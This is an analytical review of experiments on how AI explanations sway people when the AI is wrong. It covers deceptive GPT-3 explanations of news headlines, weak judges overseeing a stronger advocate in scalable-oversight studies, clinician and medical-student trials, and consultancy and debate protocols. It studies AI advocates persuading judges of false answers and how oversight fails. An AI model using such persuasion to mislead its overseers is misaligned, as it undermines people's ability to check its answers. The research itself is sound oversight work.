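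GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, wrote the explanations by completing the words "This is true because" or "This is false because", so every headline had explanations for and against it. In one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare, announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour to publicise an abortion campaign. The researchers generated five explanations for each side, ranked them automatically, checked the best ones by hand and kept 28 headlines.

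The table shows people's average ratings, calculated from the published regression.

| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict moved the average rating by 0.25 points in the wrong direction, for both false and true headlines. The article's text gives larger figures, 0.32 and 0.72, but those are regression terms that compare one effect with another and must be added to other terms to get the actual change. The verdict mattered more than the explanation. Compared with a right verdict, a wrong one with no explanation shifted ratings by 0.71 points on false headlines and 1.01 on true ones. With wrong verdicts alone, people believed the true headlines slightly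 more than the false ones, but with explanations added, they believed the false ones more.

Explanations of right verdicts helped less, by 0.07 points on false headlines and 0.15 on true ones. If a point of belief counts the same in either direction, explanations improved people's beliefs only if the AI was right more than about 70% of the time.

The researchers ran the same experiment on trivia with another 610 people, and the explanations had little effect. Belief in false statements after a wrong verdict was 3.48 without an explanation and 3.47 with one. Belief in true statements fell from 2.43 to 2.25, but the regression term for this drop was not significant. The trivia may also contain a labelling mistake. One example in the 2024 version labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is painted bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.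 If the experiment used the same label, it counted people as deceived when they had learned something true.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People changed their ratings of false headlines by 0.39 points on average after an honest explanation and by 0.68 after a deceptive one. For true headlines, the figures were 0.54 and 0.94. But people probably leaned the right way on many headlines already, which left honest explanations less room to change their ratings. Showing that the deceptive text was more persuasive in itself would require headlines on which people start out undecided.

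Some of the explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict wouldn't follow even if the whole explanation were true. Belief in false headlines averaged 2.58 after a valid deceptive explanation and 2.35 after an invalid one. The average after an invalid explanation was about the same as after a wrong verdict with no explanation. On true headlines, validity made almost no difference (2.48 and 2.46). The self-contradicting explanations about Brazil and the platypus had much the same effect. The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid ones were about different headlines. Another reason is that the researchers say they analysed only the ratings made with explanations, but their table counts all 11,780 ratings.

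People who trusted AI more moved further towards wrong verdicts, whether or not they saw an explanation. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no detectable difference. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who consider themselves knowledgeable may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations, but the summed coefficients support a weaker claim, that explanations removed most of the small protection self-rated knowledge gave. Each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge lowered belief in a false headline by about 0.16 points when people saw a wrong verdict alone, and by about 0.05 points when the verdict came with an explanation.

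### Advocates that choose their own side

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison of the two designs. Its models are now several generations old and its judges were language models rather than people, so it is useful mainly as history and for its method. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then Google's strongest model, acted as the advocate. Four models, from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, acted as judges and could question the advocate for three rounds. The questions came from nine datasets and had two possible answers each.

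In the assigned version, the advocate defended both answers to every question in separate sessions. To study open consultancy, in which the advocate picks its own side, the researchers reused these sessions. They asked Gemini each question directly and kept only the sessions in which it had defended the same answer.

Gemini's own answer was right on 88% of the questions about a text that only the advocate could read, 84% of the knowledge and reasoning questions, and 71% of the questions with images. When it was wrong, the judges' accuracy was low. Kenton and colleagues show that accuracy only in a chart, but they say that judges were equally convinced whether or not the advocate had chosen the right answer, which amounts to a d′ of about zero. For example, a judge that sided with the advocate 80% of the time would get 80% of the questions right when the advocate was right and 20% when it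 was wrong.

Judges did worse when the advocate defended a wrong answer the model had chosen than when it defended one the researchers had assigned. For right answers, the source made little difference. Tests with assigned wrong answers therefore underestimated how often these judges accept a model's own mistakes.

Simple arithmetic shows why the gap can be large. Because the advocate defended the wrong answer to every question once, the acceptance rate for assigned wrong answers is a weighted average:

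assigned rate = w × N + (1 − w) × M

Here w is the share of questions the model gets wrong by itself, N is how often judges accept those natural errors, and M is how often they accept wrong answers that the model would never have given. On the knowledge and reasoning questions, w was 16%. If judges accepted 70% of the natural errors and 40% of the others, they would accept about 45% of the assigned wrong answers, and most of those accepted would be answers that users of this model would never see.

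Kenton and colleagues suspect that N is higher than M because the questions the model gets wrong are harder than average. Their data would fit equally well if a model argues better for an answer it would give anyway. Choosing among existing sessions changed both the questions and the model's own opinion, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, had proposed letting advocates choose which answer to defend, but for a different purpose. He wanted developers to train an advocate to be as convincing as possible, let it pick a side, and trust its choice, on the theory that the truth is usually easier to argue for. In an online discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, he wrote that he wasn't surprised judges did badly when the advocate believed something false, because he saw the method as a way to extract what a model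 believes, not to catch its mistakes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in more recent judges. Model judges who heard a one-sided case tended to accept a plausible story, while those who heard no case tried to verify the answer themselves and sometimes rejected a right one because they had worked out a wrong rule.

### People checking a model's own mistakes

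No published experiment with people seems to have tested both designs on the same questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used human judges, but its single advocate defended a randomly assigned side. The first study by Recchia and colleagues is the closest experiment with people to a design in which the advocate chooses its own answer.

Researchers gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People answered, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had asked it every question beforehand and arranged the questions so that it had been right on exactly three of each person's four. Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the chat.

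People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it, which was worse than the model's 75%. They ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, so they accepted about 62% of its natural errors. The overall accuracy implies that they ended up right in about 82% of the cases where the model was right. Treating 82% and 62% as the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.6. So people could tell the model's mistakes from its right answers to some extent, unlike the judges in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues.

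In 20 of the 72 cases, GPT-3.5 helped by switching to the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The remaining 12 came from slips, outside knowledge or luck. An assigned advocate would presumably have kept defending the wrong answer in the 20 cases where GPT-3.5 switched.

Giving evaluators more time didn't help much in a second study, in which 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers and arguments and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers were right 73% to 74% of the time. They also became more confident in the model's answers, even when those were wrong.

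These results are less encouraging than those in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), where people chatting with an unreliable assistant did much better than either the assistant or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that, on the factual questions, people did worse when they chatted for more than one turn. Participants in the 2022 study may have done well by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest, which works only when people know things the model doesn't.

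### Why the two designs can disagree

A model tends to make errors on questions that people also find hard, as in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. An assigned wrong answer can just as easily be to a question people know well, so they will spot the error. Researchers can compensate by choosing hard questions, but these can be too hard. Kim and colleagues did this, and their participants accepted most of the wrong answers even without an explanation, so adding one could not raise acceptance much further.

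The arguments may differ as well. Kenton and colleagues note that the models they used were trained to be honest, which may hamper a model told to defend something false. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required their advocates to keep to one general stance, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a position they share with their opponent. Both problems would make assigned wrong answers less convincing than errors a model makes by itself.

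Instructions and selection tend to make assigned wrong answers more convincing than a model's own errors. A model told to persuade will leave out doubts that it might have mentioned in an ordinary answer, and Danry and colleagues kept the best of five explanations because they wanted to see deceptive explanations "at their best". A model's own errors often come with contradictions that reveal the mistake, as they did for Si and colleagues' participants. Training on human approval might gradually remove those contradictions, which could make a model's own errors as polished as the assigned ones.

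The share of wrong answers matters even if people are equally good at spotting them. Suppose an evaluator has a d′ of 0.6, about the level in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The threshold that gives the highest accuracy is

c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

where p is the share of answers that are right. If half are right, the best c is 0, and the evaluator accepts 38% of the wrong answers. If 75% are right, the best c is −1.83, and the evaluator accepts 94% of the wrong answers. This isn't carelessness, since with discrimination this weak even the ideal evaluator is right only slightly more than 75% of the time. Acceptance rates from an experiment where half the answers are wrong therefore can't be carried over to a system that is usually right. What people believe about the AI matters more than its actual error rate here, because experiments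 like Danry and colleagues' give participants no feedback from which to learn that rate.

Participants know that a researcher set the task, so one obviously wrong verdict on an easy headline could also make them suspect a trick and distrust the other verdicts, including the right ones. With a real system, the danger is more often that people trust it too much. A commenter on *Open consultancy* worried that judges would defer too early once a model became reasonably trustworthy. The commenter suggested that supervisors could concentrate on cases where the model is likely to be wrong, which would bring the share of wrong answers back towards half. An even split of right and wrong answers might be more realistic for studying people who check only flagged answers.

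### What each design can estimate

Errors a model makes by itself are the right ones for estimating how many of its mistakes get past people who use it or rate its answers in training. The estimate holds for that model, those questions and roughly that error rate, and it goes out of date when the model improves. Assigned wrong answers are better for estimating what happens when people are deliberately misled, for example by a propagandist using a language model or by a model that deceives on purpose. They are also better for testing whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one on the same question. The estimate for a deceptive model could be too low, however, if the advocate in the experiment is reluctant to deceive.

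An experiment could directly compare assigned wrong answers with a model's own errors. Researchers would ask two models of similar ability a large set of two-option questions several times each, and find the questions that model A consistently gets wrong and model B consistently gets right. For each one, they would collect A's own explanation of its wrong answer, along with justifications that A and B each write when told to defend that answer. They would keep weak explanations. Some participants would see only the wrong answer, and the others would also see one of the three texts. All participants would also see right answers, with the same kind of explanation, if any.

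Because the question and the wrong answer stay the same, difficulty can't explain any difference in how many people the texts mislead. If A's own explanation misled more people than its assigned one, the instruction would be making the argument worse. If A's assigned justification misled more people than B's, a model probably argues better for what it would say anyway, though the researchers would have to repeat the test with the models' roles reversed to rule out that A is the better writer. Adding questions that both models get right, and assigning wrong answers to them, would show how much of the remaining gap comes from difficulty. The researchers could also vary the share of wrong answers, say 50% for some participants and 15% for others, and tell each participant the true share.

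The experiment would have to be large. Suppose people accept about 75% of wrong answers, and an explanation raises that rate by five percentage points more in one design than in the other. Detecting this difference with the usual 80% chance takes roughly 2,400 judgments of wrong answers in each of four groups, and more because each person would give several. Danry and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 ratings on headlines alone, about half of them after wrong verdicts, so the version with half the answers wrong is feasible. With only 15% of answers wrong, the same precision would take more than three times as many judgments in total.

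## Trials with clinicians and medical students

Regulators have responded to unreliable medical AI partly by asking for explanations. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has called on developers to make a model's logic open enough for clinicians to review. Some trials of this idea use planted errors and others use the model's own errors. The most useful trials include a group that sees the model's answers without explanations.

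### Heatmaps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI that explained its predictions with pictures instead of words, so the trial is now mostly of historical interest. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working well enough. They used symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician assessed two cases unaided and six with an AI's predictions. For those six, 231 clinicians saw only the predictions and 226 also saw explanations.

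In three of the six cases, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap on the X-ray showing which areas the model had used. The biased model's heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. A clinician who noticed that a pneumonia prediction was based on the patient's bones had good reason to ignore it.

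Without help from a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The researchers estimated that heatmaps improved accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore not have helped, and even a 7.2-point improvement would recover only about two thirds of the loss.

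Malcom and Smith quote Jabbour as saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating before it can help them. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's answer, but the reader has to work out why they matter. It also gives no argument for the answer, which may be why these heatmaps didn't make the errors more persuasive either.

Other work with images suggests the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that had influenced its prediction. The last increase was small enough to be due to chance.

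### Skin photographs judged by lay people

Written explanations had a larger effect in a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on different tasks.

The lay people learned the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and irregular borders, and then decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The AI's errors were real, but the researchers chose the images so that everyone saw ten right predictions and two wrong ones, close to the model's actual accuracy. In the main comparison, people answered, saw the AI's prediction and answered again.

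One group, the answer-only condition, saw only the prediction and the model's confidence in it. The other groups also saw a heatmap, three similar photographs with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation. The model that made the predictions could not write, so the researchers gave the photograph and the diagnosis to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, and told it to explain the diagnosis in a few bullet points. The wrong answers were the first model's natural errors, but GPT-4V had to explain whichever diagnosis it was given, much like an advocate with an assigned answer.

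| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The prediction alone accounted for most of the gain when the AI was right and most of the loss when it was wrong. Adding a written explanation increased the gain by 4.8 points and the loss by 6.5 points. Each increase by itself could be due to chance. After adjustment for age, sex and similar factors, the confidence interval for the extra loss runs from 13.7 points worse to 1.3 points better. The combined effect, a swing of 11.3 points between right and wrong advice, is statistically significant (p = 0.03). So there is reasonable evidence that the explanations made people follow the AI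 more, but weaker evidence about how much harm they did when the AI was wrong.

GPT-4V rarely described features that weren't in the photograph. In one case, the AI had labelled an atypical but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Atypical moles are often asymmetrical, so a lay person who looked for the asymmetry would probably have found it. The explanation didn't mention that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

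Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness, but agreed only moderately. When the AI was right, low-quality written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by roughly 9 to 12 points more than low-quality heatmaps or photographs did. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

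### The physicians' results

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw one photograph, with no patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses. Ten of the 12 cases were eczema, Lyme disease, a common rash called pityriasis rosea, or a rare skin lymphoma. The AI again made the errors itself, but the researchers selected images so that it was right about 79% of the time. In their own tests, its average success rate across these four conditions was 48%.

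The physicians' unaided first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. A prediction without an explanation helped most (+25.8 points) and a written explanation least (+17.7), though the difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about two points, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors.

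The data support a much weaker conclusion. Physicians who were right about one time in nine had very little room for their accuracy to fall. If they were right on 10% of the cases that the AI got wrong, for example, their accuracy on those cases could fall by at most 10 points, even if they adopted every wrong diagnosis. Accuracy also misses most of the harm in an open-ended task, because a physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice but scores zero before and after.

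The physicians resisted good advice as well. Their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, even though the AI they used was right 79% of the time, so copying it would have more than doubled their score. Many did list its suggestion second or third, since at least one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. They seem to have had a high threshold for accepting advice, which isn't evidence that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

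Xu and colleagues recruited physicians through hospital networks and online platforms, but their statistical models for this group include an age category of under 18. At least one participant must have filled in the form wrongly or not been a physician.

To test the effect of experience more directly, the researchers gave 320 medical students the physicians' task. They called a participant "deferential" if that person answered correctly only on cases where the AI was also right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

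But this measure can count ignorance as deference. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases that the AI got wrong, and so would usually count as deferential. People with more knowledge would therefore appear less deferential even if everyone gave the AI's answers the same weight. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people had been less accurate than the rest before they saw the AI (65.8% against 72.5%).

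### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants in both groups saw the AI's suggestion together with the photograph, before forming a view. They then reconsidered each case with the suggestion hidden. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, describes this order as the weak point in physicians' resistance.

The evidence for that is weak. Final accuracy was almost the same in either order, differing by half a point among lay people and by two points among physicians (interval −9 to +5). The deferential share was higher when the AI came first, by about 8 points on average for lay people and by 19 points for physicians who saw written explanations. After adjustment, the physicians' increase falls to 12 points (interval −4 to +29). None of these increases is statistically significant, and all of them rely on the flawed measure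 of deference.

Xu concludes from this that doctors should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. That advice may still be sound, and it matches the results Buçinca and her colleagues got when they made people answer first, but this study adds little support for it.

### Prescriptions from GPT-4o

For *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 questions drawn at random from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical education and examinations, choosing which of five drugs to prescribe in each. GPT-4o had answered 73.4% of the full bank correctly, while the students averaged 61.7% on a short test of similar questions. The study used GPT-4o's actual errors at the rate they occurred. Half of the students saw its recommendations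 with explanations, and half saw only the recommendations.

The students divided 100 points among the five drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right, once before the advice and once after it. The payment rule rewarded them for reporting what they really believed. "Accuracy" means the share of points on the right drug. The table gives accuracy after the advice, first for all students and then split by whether the student's own first choice had been right.

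| Student's first choice | GPT-4o's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | Right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| All students | Wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when GPT-4o was wrong, both statistically significant changes. As with the skin photographs, most of the loss in accuracy came from the wrong answer itself. Even without an explanation, students who had started with the right drug left only 35.7% of their points on it after GPT-4o recommended another.

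Explanations also made students more certain. On a scale from 0.2 (no idea) to 1 (certain of one drug), their average certainty after wrong advice was 0.84 without an explanation and 0.89 with one.

### How far advice should change someone's mind

Khanna and colleagues compare the students with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose there are only two drugs, A and B, and a student thinks B has a 40% chance of being right. A source that is right 73% of the time then recommends B. This can happen in two ways:

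- B is right and the source is correct, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.73 = 0.292.
- A is right and the source is mistaken, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.27 = 0.162.

The student should now give B a probability of 0.292 / (0.292 + 0.162), or 64%. A student who treats the source as 88% accurate would get 0.352 / (0.352 + 0.072), or 83%. Both students follow the rule correctly and differ only in how reliable they think the source is.

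With five drugs, as in the experiment, the advice should have more effect. If B is wrong, a mistaken source could have named any of four wrong drugs, each equally likely in the model, so it is much less likely to have recommended B. The same student's confidence in B should rise from 40% to 88%, or to 95% if the student treats the source as 88% accurate.

The researchers then used the formula in reverse to work out, from each student's points before and after the advice, how accurate the student must have thought GPT-4o was. When the advice included explanations, students behaved on average as if GPT-4o were 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. The researchers emphasise that both figures are well above its true accuracy of 73%.

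Most of that gap does not come from the explanations. Students who saw only the recommendation behaved as if GPT-4o were 83.9% accurate when it was right and 75.8% accurate when it was wrong. Explanations added about four points when it was right and three when it was wrong. The model also assumes that students know the 73% figure, and a student who had to guess it might overrate GPT-4o without making a reasoning error.

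In the model, an explanation multiplies the weight of the advice by e^(λq), where q is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the reader. If λ is 0, the explanation has no effect. On the average figures above, the explanations multiplied the odds in favour of the recommended drug by about 1.4 when GPT-4o was right and 1.2 when it was wrong.

Khanna and colleagues argue that q must be the same on average for right and wrong advice, because GPT-4o writes its explanation without information about whether its answer is right. That doesn't follow, because a model tends to go wrong on particular kinds of questions, and its explanations may be worse on those, as ChatGPT's were when it contradicted itself in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues. Khanna and colleagues assume that GPT-4o's explanations of its prescribing errors were as convincing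 as its other explanations, but this needs to be measured.

The paper also concludes that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, because explanations increased how much students revised their beliefs nearly three times as much after wrong advice as after right advice. But students who receive right advice have often already chosen that drug, so they have less room to revise their beliefs. A fairer test is the accuracy that students implicitly attributed to GPT-4o, which was about 8 points higher for right advice than for wrong advice without explanations and 9 points higher with them. Students therefore had some ability to tell the two apart, and explanations barely changed it.

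Half of the students saw GPT-4o's top two drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%, instead of one recommendation. After wrong advice, explanations lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points and the other students' by 3.1. Khanna and colleagues take this to mean that stating uncertainty makes explanations more harmful, but the difference between the two drops is only about one standard error. After wrong advice, students who saw percentages with an explanation put 11.6% of their points on the right drug, slightly more than the 10.4% that students put on it when they saw a single recommendation without an explanation. The percentages seem to have helped a little when GPT-4o was wrong, and the explanations seem to have removed much of that benefit.

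### When the explanations were worth having

For the lay people judging moles, the break-even rule h/(g + h) gives 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5), so the written explanation would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. For the medical students, the threshold is about 44%. In each study, the AI's accuracy was well above the threshold, and the explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 points.

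The conclusion depends on how bad an accepted error is. In the mole study, the explanations did more harm than good if a loss on wrong advice counts more than about 3.7 times as much as a gain on right advice. In the prescribing study, the threshold is about 3.5 times. Equal weights seem fair for the prescriptions, because a student ends up with the wrong drug either by rejecting right advice or by accepting wrong advice. They are harder to defend for the moles, since a missed melanoma can kill and a false alarm usually leads only to a visit to the doctor. AI mostly helped lay people avoid false alarms, raising their accuracy by 11 points on harmless moles and by half a point on melanomas.

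The average for the medical students also combines two different groups. When students' first choice was wrong, explanations raised accuracy by 13.8 points if GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 1.3 if GPT-4o was wrong, so explanations from almost any AI would help on balance. When their first choice was right, the gain was only 0.6 points and the loss was 14.4, so an AI would have to be right more than 96% of the time for its explanations to help. The published averages imply that GPT-4o was right about 84% of the time on the questions students had first answered correctly. Explanations therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 2 points on those questions, while raising it by about 8 points on the rest.

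### Planted errors and warnings about accuracy

In one of their two trials with physicians, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the AI's advice. Among the 44 physicians in this trial, those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those who received sound advice. This comparison shows how much wrong advice lowered scores overall, but it doesn't show how much of the drop an explanation would account for.

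In the other trial, which had 72 physicians, cues about accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points. Explanations added less overall in both the mole study and the prescribing study, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Accuracy cues help physicians judge when to be careful, which one-sided explanations usually fail to do.

### Whether expertise protects

Xu and colleagues found that physicians resisted the AI's errors, while Khanna and colleagues found that explanations harmed the most competent students most. The table shows the effect of adding an explanation to the AI's prediction in each trial. The figures for Xu's physicians are adjusted for personal characteristics.

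| Participants | Explanation | Unaided accuracy | Explanation's effect when the AI was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues: 457 clinicians | Heatmap | 73.0% | +1.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Xu and colleagues: 623 lay people | Written | 69.7% | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Xu and colleagues: 153 physicians | Written | 11.5% | −10.0 | +2.8 |
| Khanna and colleagues: 257 medical students | Written | 61.7% | +6.3 | −4.9 |

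The physicians stand out because the written explanation seems to have made them less willing to follow correct advice without making them more willing to follow wrong advice. Both estimates are very uncertain. The interval for the effect when the AI was wrong runs from −9.3 to +14.9 points, which includes a harm as large as the one found in lay people.

According to Zewe, Xu thinks clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible for doctors in general, but it fits these physicians poorly because the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong. They may simply have been wary of text from an AI. By contrast, dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) trusted an AI more when its predictions came with a text explanation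 and marked regions of the image than when it gave predictions alone.

The evidence that explanations of wrong answers do more harm to more competent students is also weak. Khanna and colleagues split the students at the median by the accuracy of their first answers and by their confidence. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 12.4 points among accurate but unsure students, 5.9 points among accurate and confident students, and 3 to 4 points among less accurate students. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and the difference between more and less competent students when GPT-4o was wrong is not statistically significant.

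After wrong advice without an explanation, the more competent students kept about 20% of their points on the right drug, compared with about 10% for the others. When the advice came with an explanation, the more competent students kept 10.0% to 12.5% and the others 4.9% to 7.6%. In relative terms, the share kept was 55% lower with an explanation among the accurate but unsure students, and 28% to 43% lower in the other three groups.

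These results conflict less than they appear to. Knowledge lets people reject some wrong answers, and the better students rejected more of them whether or not they saw an explanation. But an explanation can lead people to accept some wrong answers they would otherwise have rejected, which can't happen to someone who would have accepted those answers anyway. This fits what Danry and colleagues found about self-rated knowledge and news headlines. So experts may well accept fewer wrong answers than novices while still losing more accuracy when they see a plausible explanation.

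Expertise doesn't make clinicians immune to wrong advice. The clinicians in Jabbour et al. had a baseline accuracy of 73%, which left plenty of room for decline, and biased predictions without explanations lowered it by 11 percentage points. There is still no trial that gives novices and specialists the same cases, chosen so that the specialists usually know the answer, and records whether each person adopts the AI's wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues say their lay and physician tasks are not directly comparable.

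Khanna and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving explanations only to less competent doctors, which they estimate would be worth 43% more than giving them to everyone, but their arithmetic doesn't support this. Their 4.7-point gain applies only to the less competent half. If the other half sees no explanations and gains nothing, the average gain is about 2.3 points, less than the 3.3 points from giving explanations to everyone. The dollar values are also wrong. A gain of 3.3 points over 500 million diagnoses, at $11,000 per error, comes to about $180 billion, not the $1.82 billion they report. By their figures, accurate but unsure students were the only group that did worse on balance with explanations, by 0.7 points, which is well within chance.

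## Judges who hear one advocate or two opposing ones

The physicians and students in the medical trials could examine the photograph or the case for themselves. In most experiments on consultancy and debate, the judge cannot do this and has to rely on what the advocates choose to reveal, much as a person might one day depend on an AI system that knows far more than they do. Most of these experiments date from before 2025, and their AI advocates were GPT-4 or weaker, so the accuracy figures are out of date. The experiments are still the main evidence on how one-sided and two-sided arguments affect people.

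### How the experiments work

Researchers usually take their questions from QuALITY, a collection of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and use its science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. They keep the questions that most people got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds but that everyone got right with unlimited time. Each question comes with its right answer and the wrong answer that readers found most tempting. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, set the pattern for later studies:

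1. The judge, who has not read the story, reads the question and both answers and says how likely each one is.
2. The two debaters, or the lone advocate in a consultancy, read the whole story. The researchers give a lone advocate the right answer to defend half the time.
3. Each debater writes up to 750 characters, of which 250 can be quotations. Software highlights quotations that match the story word for word. A lone advocate gets twice as much space.
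4. The judge comments or asks questions, gives a new probability, and decides whether to stop or pay a small penalty for another round.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once scores −1 for saying 50%, while one who gives an answer 80% scores −0.32 if that answer is right and −2.32 if it is wrong. Judges therefore do best by reporting their real confidence.

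### Why a lone advocate's tone reveals so little

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human passengers in a story. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both advocates quoted the same passage, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The advocate for the wrong answer argued that masters who want their captives intact are probably bounty hunters. The story never mentions bounty hunters, but a judge who hasn't read it can't know that.

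Questioning a lone advocate doesn't necessarily help the judge. Suppose the judge asks whether anything in the story contradicts the answer. An honest advocate would say no because nothing does, but a dishonest one would also say no to hide a contradiction. If both would give the same reply, a judge who was 50% confident in the answer should stay at 50%. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found this problem when they reviewed their judges' mistakes. The judges often suspected that evidence was missing and asked for it, but when they didn't get it, they couldn't tell whether it existed.

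### Short debates in 2022

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), freelance writers argued for the right or the wrong answer and chose up to three quotations in support. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to pick an answer, with the whole story available. They did worst with the story alone and best when they also had the quotations for both answers. Adding the written arguments to the quotations gave no further improvement. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments, but they were no more or less accurate than the rest.

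The two-turn version added a counterargument to each argument, gave judges five minutes, and used the 16 best judges from a pilot. With quotations alone, judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. With arguments and counterarguments added, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the arguments made judges confidently wrong more often. That effect disappeared when Parrish and colleagues changed the scoring to favor abstaining unless judges were at least 75% sure.

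These judges could look at the story, and the comparison group already had evidence for both answers. The experiments therefore tested whether adding arguments to the evidence helped, and it didn't. Michael and Khan instead tested whether judges who depend entirely on advocates do better with two than with one.

### Longer debates about a story the judge can't read

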